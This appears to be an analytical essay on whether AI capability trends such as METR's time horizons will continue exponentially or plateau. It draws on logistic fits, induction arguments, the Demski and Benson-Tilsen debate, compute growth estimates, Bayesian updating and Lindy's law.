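| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
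|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the shortest period, which has the fewest models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the first signs of faster progress in 2024 were based on only six data points.

The new tasks account for part of the speed-up. On them, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves did not change. But the doubling time also shortens on the old tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

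A shortening doubling time is evidence against a single exponential, and stronger evidence against a single logistic, whose doubling time can only get longer. A new, faster trend may have begun in 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI compared eight possible trends by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later data. On three of four measures, including METR's, the best prediction came from two separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

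Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems on which a model gets only five attempts. None of its eight trends levels off, so the comparison shows that progress got faster but not whether it will last.

### When the tasks run out

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons. It had used a penalty that made each model's success rate fall too gently as tasks got longer, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) had recorded as 14.5 hours in February, fell to just under 12. At a four-month doubling time, that drop equals about one month of progress, so the mistake hardly affected the long-run trend.

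A more serious problem is that METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours. As models approach that limit, the estimate depends more and more on how METR calculates it. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. This happened because the calculation assumes a smooth curve, and a few odd failures on easy tasks flatten it, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them.

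Such a limit can hide a plateau. If AI systems stopped improving at a true horizon of 60 hours, they would succeed at most of METR's tasks, and the results could not reliably distinguish 60 hours from 600. The limit can also create a false plateau, because better models stop getting better scores when the only tasks left unsolved are badly written or have faulty scoring. METR's longer tasks of November 2026 raise the limit, but if they are harder for AI than their length suggests, the measured horizon will rise more slowly even if AI keeps improving at the same pace.

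### What the horizon measures

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something like this among the existing tasks. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty mostly rises steadily each time the human time doubles, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the same relation between time and difficulty in longer tasks.

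Their result bears on an early criticism by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *The latest AI scaling graph* calls METR's mixture of human time and AI accuracy "very weird and arbitrary". The graph gave two minutes for counting the words in a passage and 11 minutes for finding a fact on the web, but the time needed to count words depends on the passage's length. METR can reply that it times people on the exact passage that the AI gets. That clarifies what the numbers mean, but not whether they predict difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that they do across METR's tasks as a whole, but both of these examples fall in the range where human time is a very weak predictor.

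Nathan Witkin argues more broadly in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR accepts much of the first criticism and says its tasks are cleaner than real work. On the second, it describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years' experience, most of them from leading universities. But it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

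These faults affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still correct. The growth rate is wrong only if the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. They probably are, since the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates. METR's rough guess is that correcting for this would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. At the recent pace, a 30% cut is two months of progress and a 60% cut is just over five. That error is small for a trend that goes back to 2019, but large when judging whether progress slowed over the past six months.

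Witkin's point about realism is stronger when people apply the trend to work in general. In a discussion on Transformer, one reader replied that critics should state exactly how far they expect the trend to carry over, and noted that METR had since looked at other kinds of tasks. METR found similar exponential growth there, with very different horizons. But on video tasks, how long a task takes people was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of office tasks.

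Even where the horizon measures something real, its exponential shape depends on the choice of scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that METR's steep curve and the nearly straight line of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales. If ability stops growing, both will go flat, but they can start to slow at different dates. For example, a logistic curve plotted in minutes is steepest at its midpoint, but on METR's usual scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, the same curve is steepest at the start and its slope falls from then on.

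### The Wharton curve

The best-known attempt to fit an S-curve to METR's data is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. They concluded that AI capabilities might plateau soon.

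The paper says little about the ceiling, but one can estimate it. In the team's figures, the best horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 to 115 minutes in June, when it was steepest. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so this one would level off between three and four hours.

They got this result partly by minimising the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimises the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% is an error of 35 minutes, while missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two is an error of about 5 minutes, which counts a fortieth as much once squared. The curve therefore fits the last few models closely and is barely affected by the first several years. The team reports a mean squared error of 27 for its curve, against 340 for METR's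 exponential, but warns that the comparison is unfair because METR's method wasn't designed to minimise that quantity.

Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies a system's basic ability by its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. In the model, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's old seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. They presented this model as a plausible alternative and said that continued exponential growth was plausible too.

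On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the paper first among examples of people seeing S-curves too early, and writes that the next model released after the analysis landed far above the curve. The records support him on the simple curve, though his account needs some corrections. The paper, dated 9 February 2026, omits Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December 2025 at 289 minutes on the old tasks. That estimate was already above the curve's ceiling, though its uncertainty interval extended well below that ceiling.

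Opus 4.6 came out four days before the paper, and METR published its result eleven days after it. The model's 12-hour horizon is more than three times the level at which the simple curve flattens. Even METR's lowest alternative figure, 7 hours and 11 minutes with public tasks excluded, is about twice that level.

The two-part model's forecast was also too low, but so was METR's old trend. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of just under four hours for February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By May, METR was reporting at least 16 hours. Opus 4.6 was also far above the exponential that the Wharton team was criticising, so it is poor evidence for that exponential.

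The two-part model predicted a flattening from July 2026, which is harder to check because METR added nothing to its original chart after May. Records on Epoch AI's index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, which is too early to decide the question. METR's November update counts against a plateau, because it reports continued gains on tasks that a program can check. A later version of the paper has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The team was right on that narrower point, since two curves that fitted the same data gave very different forecasts, and both were too low within weeks.

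### Do all exponentials become S-curves?

People often respond to charts of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. This is true of anything physical in a finite world, but it doesn't specify when growth will slow. In Alexander's other two examples, experts misjudged when a trend would level off. In one, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline in some countries' birth rates would soon flatten out, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. Everyone knew the decline had a limit, since a birth rate can't go below zero, but this didn't help anyone predict when it would slow.

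His other example is solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The agency describes these projections as scenarios based on governments' policies, so they weren't quite predictions, but they misled readers who treated them as predictions.

Other trends slowed down. The speed record for aircraft rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, which the SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the technical limit, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay to go beyond it. But the rocket-powered X-15 had flown twice as fast in 1967, and the record levels off at 3,500 only because its rules exclude rockets. The percentage growth rate of world population peaked in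 the 1960s, and the total has since risen in nearly a straight line, by about a billion every twelve years.

One measure of a technology can keep growing after a related one levels off, as happened with computer chips. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a trend now called Moore's law. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the number kept growing for decades. The speed at which chips run had also been rising, but it stalled in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Forecasts of the number of components would therefore have held up better than forecasts of the speed of a single processor.

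Examples like these can't show how often people call a plateau too early, because people choose examples that support their point. Alexander was collecting cases where forecasters saw an S-curve too soon, and a sceptic could collect cases where people extended a line too far. A fair count would start with trends chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and would use forecasts recorded at the time.

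Repeated failures to predict the end of a trend also sound worse than they are. Suppose a trend lasts 20 years, and every year a pessimist predicts that it will end within the year. She is wrong 19 times and right once, while an optimist who always predicts one more year of growth is right 19 times. Their scores only reflect how long the trend lasted, which is already clear from the chart. Until the trend ends, the pessimist will have been wrong every time, whether the trend has one year left or fifty.

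Forecasters can know what will cause a plateau and still be unable to date it. Alexander gives epidemics as an example that people can forecast if they know how fast the infection spreads, how soon people recover and how many can still catch it. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) is much less hopeful. It fits a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's Covid-19 figures. While cases were still rising, even a visible slowdown didn't show when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to bring one about. Simulated data with no errors gave the same result, because tiny differences in the estimated rates grow into very different epidemics. The paper concludes that forecasters can give probabilities for the various outcomes, but not a precise date. AI forecasters have nothing as good as the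 equations for an epidemic.

### One S-curve after another

A trend can continue even as each technology behind it levels off. When propeller aircraft approached their speed limit, jets took over and the speed record kept rising. Someone who studied only propellers would have been right about that limit but would have underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly. Many people think AI progress works the same way, with reasoning models taking over as gains from larger models slowed. The Wharton team and Epoch AI largely agree about the past, since both find that reasoning models brought a new wave of progress.

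Ge and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that if overall ability is the product of several S-curves that level off one after another, it keeps growing until the last one levels off. But each curve that flattens lowers the growth rate by the amount it had contributed. With three equal S-curves, the growth rate drops to two thirds of its original value, then one third, then almost zero. METR's doubling times have become shorter, so if this model is right, new sources of growth have more than made up for the ones that ran out.

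However, the next wave may not arrive before the current one levels off. Jets were ready when propellers reached their limit, but the official airspeed record set by a jet in 1976 still stands. If AI's next wave is late, progress will flatten for a while, and earlier measurements can't be used to predict how long.

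## From steady progress to "no hard limit"

Past growth can't show whether AI's next wave will arrive in time, so anyone who expects the trend to reach AGI also needs a view about what could stop it. Often that view is that no hard limit will. A hard limit is a level of capability that a given method, or every method, can't exceed regardless of effort. The claim that there is no hard limit can mean several things, and a forecast of AGI by 2032, for example, doesn't depend on all of them.

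| Claim | What would make it false | Does AGI by 2032 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no limit to what AI can do | A limit anywhere, even far above human ability | No |
| Any limit lies above AGI | A limit below AGI that no method can pass | Yes |
| No limit will stop progress before 2032 | A limit that stops progress in 2031, even if AGI came in 2030 | Only until AGI arrives |
| People will keep overcoming obstacles as fast as before | One obstacle that takes much longer than earlier ones | Not if few obstacles remain |

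A forecast that AGI will arrive has to assume that any limit on AI lies above AGI. It doesn't need the stronger claim that AI has no limit at all, which sceptics often attack and which is easy to refute. But the assumption it does need doesn't give a date. Someone could be certain that any limit lies above AGI and still expect AGI in 2150, because a problem that people can solve may take them a century.

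For a short timeline to be right, every obstacle between today's systems and AGI must be overcome by the predicted date. One method may overcome them all, or new methods may replace old ones, as jets replaced propellers. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to need new methods. He compares extrapolating from current methods to seeing carriages go from one horse to eight and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can tow a skyscraper.

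The probability of AGI by 2032 can't be higher than the probability that no obstacle delays it past then. Someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 90% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that no obstacle will, while someone who gives it 30% can think one probably will. Alexander wants sceptics to explain why the trend would stop, but he doesn't rule out an obstacle himself. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034 and a 25% chance of coming only after 2045, if at all. The 25% is partly for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

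### The argument from steady progress

People rarely write out the argument that takes them from past progress to AGI. A fair version would be:

1. AI has progressed steadily.
2. The abilities that have progressed are the ones AGI requires.
3. Nothing known will stop this progress before it reaches AGI.
4. So AI will reach AGI.

The measurements in the previous section support the first premise, at least for well-defined tasks. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a trend continues unless something known stops it.

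The philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can prove an assumption of this kind. We expect bread to nourish us because it always has. If someone asks why the future should resemble the past, we can answer that it always has before, but that answer assumes what it is meant to prove. Hume didn't conclude that people should stop expecting bread to nourish them, and he thought they couldn't.

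His problem doesn't favour either side in the dispute about AI. Sceptics also reason from the past to the future when they say that this wave of excitement about AI will end in disappointment because earlier ones did. Both sides have to rely on some regularity, and they disagree about which one.

Bertrand Russell gave a famous example of relying on the wrong one in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the morning it died, the chicken had more evidence than ever that it would be fed. To predict its death, it needed to know why the man was feeding it or what had happened to other chickens, and more days of being fed wouldn't have told it either.

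Nelson Goodman described a further difficulty, which he called the new riddle of induction, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose we call something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the first pattern, we predict that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, but if we extend the second, we predict that it will be blue. Both patterns fit the record, so we can't choose between them from the record alone. Goodman answered that we should prefer words like "green" because people have used them successfully in many earlier predictions.

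With AI, that answer doesn't help much, because the competing descriptions are all ordinary. Most of METR's results up to mid-2026 fit both "AI systems succeed at longer and longer tasks" and "AI systems succeed at longer and longer tasks when a program can check the answer". The two descriptions lead to different predictions about running a school, and only tests on work that no program can check will show which is better. The poor results on some judgement tasks in METR's November update are evidence for the narrower description.

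Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as TsviBT, gives an example of how a broad description can mislead. In a comment on his post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he imagines someone who sees a search engine for the first time and doesn't know that people wrote the pages it finds. To this person, a computer that could never write a poem now seems to produce excellent ones after a few keystrokes. Anyone who classed this as progress in "capabilities" and extended the trend would have expected computers to write new poems soon, but search engines were not a step towards that.

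### The demand for an explanation

The physicist David Deutsch argues that extending a trend without a theory of what causes it is no better than believing in magic. Critics of forecasts based on AI companies' revenue say much the same. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $9 trillion in three more years and $2.7 quadrillion in six, about 24 times the world's current annual output. That can't happen without an extraordinary transformation, so some people treat the growth as a sign that one is coming, while the critics reply that the growth could just as well stop.

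They are right that an impossible extrapolation is no evidence for whatever would make it possible. But a forecaster can still draw a more modest conclusion from revenue. If customers paid AI companies several trillion dollars a year, that would be good evidence that AI was doing a large share of the world's paid work. Each year of fast growth makes that outcome more likely, even if nobody expects the growth to last six years.

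Deutsch's demand is also too strict if it means that nobody may extend a trend without a full explanation. People predicted eclipses from regularities in the record long before they understood gravity. And forecasters have part of an explanation for AI progress. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that they know how data centres work and what they cost, are unsure how long researchers can keep getting around data shortages, and don't know why larger models improve so predictably or whether that might stop. So they can explain the growth in AI's inputs much better than they can explain how those inputs produce ability.

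Even a partial explanation of a trend can help show where it could break. AI's past improvement alone gives no reason to expect a break in one year more than another. But because the improvement depends partly on spending that more than doubles each year, we can see that the part driven by spending will have to slow down.

### Climbing towards the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that its optimists kept wrongly assuming that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each higher branch sets a new record and brings the monkey closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing trees.

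Dreyfus had good examples. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could move blocks in a simulated world and discuss them in fairly natural English. Many researchers hoped to extend such programs step by step to the real world. This failed because the programs worked only in worlds with a few kinds of object and a few facts about each.

The fallacy is to assume a continuum without evidence, but the continuum may still exist. The first aeroplane flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds and was a first step towards crossing the Atlantic. An observer at the time could have distinguished it from the monkey's climb by asking what the next stage required. A longer flight needed more of what the Wright brothers already had, such as lift, thrust and control, while a trip to the moon needs things that a tree doesn't provide at any height.

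The range of things a system can do also matters. SHRDLU could do one kind of thing in one small world. Current AI systems write programs, translate, summarise and prove theorems, and the same basic training produced all of these abilities. It would be strange if that range had nothing to do with general intelligence. But these systems could still lack something essential, as Benson-Tilsen believes.

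### The dispute over novel tasks

In their 2025 exchange, Benson-Tilsen and Demski agree that AI systems do much worse on truly novel tasks than on familiar ones. Benson-Tilsen says the argument for short timelines must therefore depend on an assumption that its supporters leave out. They may believe that AI's successes have been getting more creative and will continue to do so, that AI doesn't need to be creative because it only has to help human researchers invent something that is, or that AI is already fully creative. Each belief would need its own evidence, which a list of tasks that AI can now do doesn't provide.

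He uses "creativity" to mean more than producing something new. A child largely works out for herself what a chair is, and then learns that other people call it "chair". He thinks AI systems mostly get such concepts ready-made from human writing, which records people's conclusions but leaves out most of the thinking and failed attempts that led to them.

Demski had begun with a simpler argument. He rated the writing of OpenAI's models at roughly elementary-school level in 2018, middle-school in 2019, high-school in 2020 and undergraduate in 2023, and that of an Anthropic model at graduate level in 2024. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the systems learn from data that people produced. A student who learns only by copying her teachers will probably end up about as good as they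 are.

Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated. But he pointed out that companies had already twice changed how they train models, and he thought each change had raised the ceiling.

| What the model learns from | Highest level it could reach, in Demski's view |
|---|---|
| Text that people wrote | Whatever people can produce in large amounts |
| People's ratings of its answers | Whatever people can recognise as better |
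| Tests that check its answers automatically | Whatever anyone can test |

This is a good reply for mathematics and programming. A program can check a proof that no person could have found, so human ability is not a limit there. For work that nobody can test quickly, such as choosing a research question, Demski's argument depends on skills carrying over from tasks that can be tested. He expects they will, but Benson-Tilsen sees little reason to expect this.

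They also disagreed about what the recent speed of progress shows. Demski compared it to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water used to be an inch deep and is now several feet deep, so he is worried even though he can't see exactly how high the dam is. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water had risen so fast because someone opened another dam upstream, which is now fully open. He meant that models had improved by absorbing the stock of human writing, which companies can do only once. Demski doubted that all the gains from this had arrived. He also thought they might burst a second dam by letting researchers quickly combine and test every existing idea about AI.

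If Benson-Tilsen is right about the cause, the earlier growth is poor evidence about the future, however steady it was. Progress after the change of method is better evidence. METR's and Epoch AI's results show that models that learned from automatic tests kept improving at least as fast as before. That counts against the idea that the supply of human text drove nearly all of the growth, though most of the measured tasks were the kind the new training suits.

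### Patching one shortcoming after another

Someone who attended an earlier live discussion between the two men objected that Demski was playing whack-a-mole. He could suggest a fix for each shortcoming of AI systems that a critic named, but he should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI researchers can keep fixing shortcomings for as long as they like, because a failed attempt to make a system more capable wastes only time and money, and they can try again. He added that they don't have to fix everything themselves, because AI can help with the rest if it becomes good enough at AI research.

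Unlimited attempts are a good reason to expect success eventually, but a short timeline requires success by a certain date. Suppose AGI needs solutions to six problems, such as learning continuously and planning over long periods, and each has an 80% chance of being solved by 2032. If the problems are unrelated, the chance that researchers solve all six in time is only 26%. If one advance would solve them all, the chance is 80%. The likelihood of a short timeline therefore depends heavily on whether AI's weaknesses have one cause or many, and a record of fixing them one at a time doesn't show which is true.

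Each side also objects to how the other argues. Demski worries that "creativity" will come to mean whatever AI can't do yet. Benson-Tilsen objects, in TsviBT's post, that when a program does something we thought required general intelligence, people become more confident that the program is general but overlook that they should also become more confident that the task never required it. Chess is the standard example, since people once thought a machine that could beat the world champion would have to be intelligent in other ways too.

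Both complaints are reasonable, and the remedy for both is to name the tests in advance. When pressed, Benson-Tilsen named three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do within a few years:

- invent many mathematical concepts of their own that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later said he should have asked for 1,000 or 3,000 times less)

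Later models have made some of the examples in the debate outdated. Demski had found that language models explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, very well but made basic mistakes when applying it in a slightly new way. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and in newer models such errors were only harder to find. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists what AI systems have reportedly produced since then, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of these manuscripts are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which would catch the kind of hidden error Demski described.

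These results go well beyond what Demski saw in 2025, but they don't settle Benson-Tilsen's first test, because a new proof may use only existing concepts. They also come from mathematics, where automatic checking works best. Developers usually measure efficiency by how much computing a given level of performance takes, but Benson-Tilsen's data test concerns a different kind of efficiency.

A different test came from a reader of the debate who thought AI's main weakness was acting on its own over long periods. He pointed out that an Anthropic model had run a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would, and said that a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's figures for 2026 have reached that range. He could still object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, but by his own standard he should have largely changed his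 mind.

By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his probability for 2029 from about 50% to about 30%. He had concluded that, for success by then, one or two more big changes in training would have to be enough to produce AI that makes major discoveries, or larger models would have to reach that point on their own before the money ran out. Benson-Tilsen still put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. Neither man claimed to be certain whether a hard limit exists.

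### What might stop AI first

The third premise, that nothing known will stop progress before AGI, is easier to judge one possible obstacle at a time. The laws of physics limit how small a transistor can be and how little energy a calculation can use. Human brains work within these limits, so they can't rule out human-level intelligence, but they could still make computers improve more slowly. The record that Genewein and colleagues cite shows little sign of that. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

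Shortages of money, chips, power or data are more pressing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three rates gives the growth in "effective compute":

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

They round this down to 10 and warn that each rate is uncertain. At that pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years.

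Investment can't keep growing this fast for long. Annual spending of half a trillion dollars, growing 2.5-fold each year, would exceed today's world output within six years. If investment stayed at its current level, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three. So a shortage of money alone would slow AI down but not stop it.

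The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects computing power to become scarce around 2028 and says the shortage could slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms depend heavily on it. If the shortage halved the exponential rate at which algorithms improve, a thousandfold increase would take about seven years. Demski similarly thought growth in training runs might falter after 2028 and could hardly continue past 2030. He therefore thought very powerful AI was unusually likely to arrive in the years before 2030 and much less likely to arrive in the years just after.

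Alexander suggests that AI may find it harder to improve near the top of the human range, because few people write at that level and there is less data to learn from. Genewein and colleagues think companies may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly, by letting systems practise in simulations and in the real world and learn from the results. They also expect that computing can keep growing until the end of the decade, and point to large investments in power and data centres. But although they work at a company with good reason to hope for growth, they say the current approach may equally reach its "natural" limits by then.

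A proven limit can also apply to one method without applying to a system that uses the method together with other tools. Demski gives the example of matching opening and closing brackets. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can do this only up to some depth of nesting, even if the network is many times the size of a human brain, while a person with a pencil can keep going. This limit hardly matters in practice, because a language model can write a short program that matches brackets to any depth.

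Other weaknesses may be harder to get around. After training, a language model's network stops changing, so what it learns on the job has to fit into the text it can read at one time. Companies give models notes and files to compensate, but Alexander thinks these might prove inadequate. Benson-Tilsen thinks a deeper problem is that the models' concepts stay fixed, while people keep reshaping theirs as they meet new cases. Nobody has shown that either weakness is permanent or that a known method will remove it.

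### A claimed proof that AGI is out of reach

The strongest possible limit would be a proof that machines can't reach human-like intelligence at all. Guerzhoy (2026) uses the theory of computation to sort arguments for such a limit. One kind of argument is that a necessary task is not computable, so no program could ever do it. Another is that a program could do it but would need an impossible amount of time. A third is that the task is feasible, but a system couldn't learn it from any realistic amount of data.

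In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. This means that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could feasibly solve larger cases. If they were right, companies could keep improving AI at small tasks without ever coming near AGI, and their steady progress would give no sign of the limit ahead.

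Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed, meaning which situations occur and how people respond to them. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases people care about. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but programs find it for real maps with thousands of cities because real maps aren't the worst case. Human behaviour is also highly structured, and a proof has to account for that structure to apply to systems that exploit it.

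Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Its supporters would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive biases, the tendency of every learning system to find some patterns much more easily than others. A system whose biases suit the data can learn quickly where one without them would fail. His reply leaves the question of whether AGI is possible where it was before the theorem, so a forecaster has little reason to change her probability.

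### What the human brain proves

People who doubt that there is a limit below AGI often point to the human brain, which is generally intelligent, weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. So general intelligence is physically possible and doesn't require much power. It also doesn't require trillions of words, since a teenager has heard and read only a tiny fraction of what a large language model trains on. Any shortage of written data must therefore limit only current methods, not learning itself.

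The brain is evidence for AGI on digital computers only if a computer can carry out the processes behind human understanding. Most researchers think it can, because they see the brain as a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that some of these processes are beyond any computer, but he has persuaded few others.

A commenter on TsviBT's post uses the brain to make a stronger argument. Evolution produced the brain by trial and error, so building intelligence can't be too hard for a planet-wide blind search. Human engineers are much cleverer than evolution, and with language models they have got past at least some of the obstacles far faster. The commenter concludes that there can't be many hard obstacles left.

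This puts a ceiling on the difficulty, but a very high one, since evolution had billions of years and countless organisms to work with. Evolution may also have been lucky. Any species that can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if it failed to evolve on a billion others. Benson-Tilsen also points out in the debate that evolution selected for success over whole lifetimes. A small genetic change that made someone think better after twenty years could spread, while AI training mostly rewards success on tasks that finish quickly, so engineers can search faster than evolution and still miss what it found.

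Birds gave people the same kind of proof about flight. Leonardo da Vinci studied them around 1500 and correctly concluded that something heavier than air could fly, but he would have been wrong to expect people to do it soon. The first aeroplane came four hundred years later, and it didn't flap its wings. The brain is strong evidence that some method can reach human level, but it is hardly any evidence about whether current methods can, or when.

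### What three unbroken years would show

Even with no theory of what might stop AI, every year of steady progress is some evidence that nothing will. Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to there being no limit before AGI. She gives the other 60% to a limit that is equally likely to stop the trend in any of the next ten years. Three years pass, AGI hasn't arrived, and the trend is unbroken. If there is no limit, this was certain to happen. If there is one, it had a 70% chance of not having appeared yet. Her new probability that there is no limit is:

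0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.4 / 0.82 ≈ 49%

Three years of uninterrupted progress raise her confidence by only nine percentage points, because she mostly expected them whether or not there is a hard limit. Five such years would bring it to 57%, and nine to 87%.

Meanwhile, the chance that the limit appears in the coming year grows. At the start, she gave a 6% chance to it appearing in the first year. After three years without it, the chance that it appears in the fourth is 7.3%, because the limit, if there is one, has fewer years left in which to appear. She is right to be both more confident that the trend will reach AGI and more worried about next year.

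How much an unbroken trend proves depends on when and where she expected it to break. In the next table, only that assumption changes, and her starting probability stays at 40%.

| If there is a limit, she expects it | Chance it hasn't appeared after three years | New probability of no limit |
|---|---|---|
| In any of the next 30 years | 90% | 43% |
| In any of the next 10 years | 70% | 49% |
| In any of the next 4 years | 25% | 73% |
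| At any of the next 10 doublings of the time horizon | 10% | 87% |
| Only in abilities that the trend doesn't measure | 100% | 40% |

A trend's survival is most informative when someone had predicted that it would break. If a critic says that AI will stall by 2028 for lack of data, and it doesn't, people should take that particular obstacle much less seriously. If she says only that the trend must end some day, its continuation is almost no evidence against her claim.

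The row about doublings shows why fast progress can be stronger evidence than slow progress. If the limit is a level of ability rather than a date, the strength of the evidence depends on how many levels AI has passed. At one doubling every four months, AI would go through nine doublings in three years, ruling out nine of the ten places where she thought the limit might be. At one doubling a year, it would rule out only three in the same period, leaving her at 49%.

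In the last row, her probability doesn't change, because she expected the time horizon to keep growing whether or not AI can learn to form new concepts.

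## What to assume when the process is not understood

The forecaster in that example began with an unjustified 40% probability that no limit lies below AGI. People with no theory of AI progress still have to start from some number. Several rules are meant to supply one from very little information, often just how long something has lasted.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law, Alexander's default for a trend nobody understands, follows from an assumption about lifetimes. Suppose that doubling a lifetime halves the chance of reaching it, so that a process is half as likely to last 20 years as 10. This is the simplest case of a Pareto distribution. If *T* is the total lifetime and *t₀* the shortest possible one, then:

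P(*T* > *t*) = *t₀* / *t*

For a process that has already lasted *t* years, the chance of lasting at least *s* more is the chance of reaching *t* + *s* divided by the chance of reaching *t*:

(*t₀* / (*t* + *s*)) / (*t₀* / *t*) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

So the process ends within *s* more years with probability *s* / (*t* + *s*). The shortest lifetime cancels out, so we don't need to know it. When *s* equals *t*, the probability is 50%, which is Lindy's law.

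On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the rule by imagining that you walk past a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was 10 minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another within the next hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

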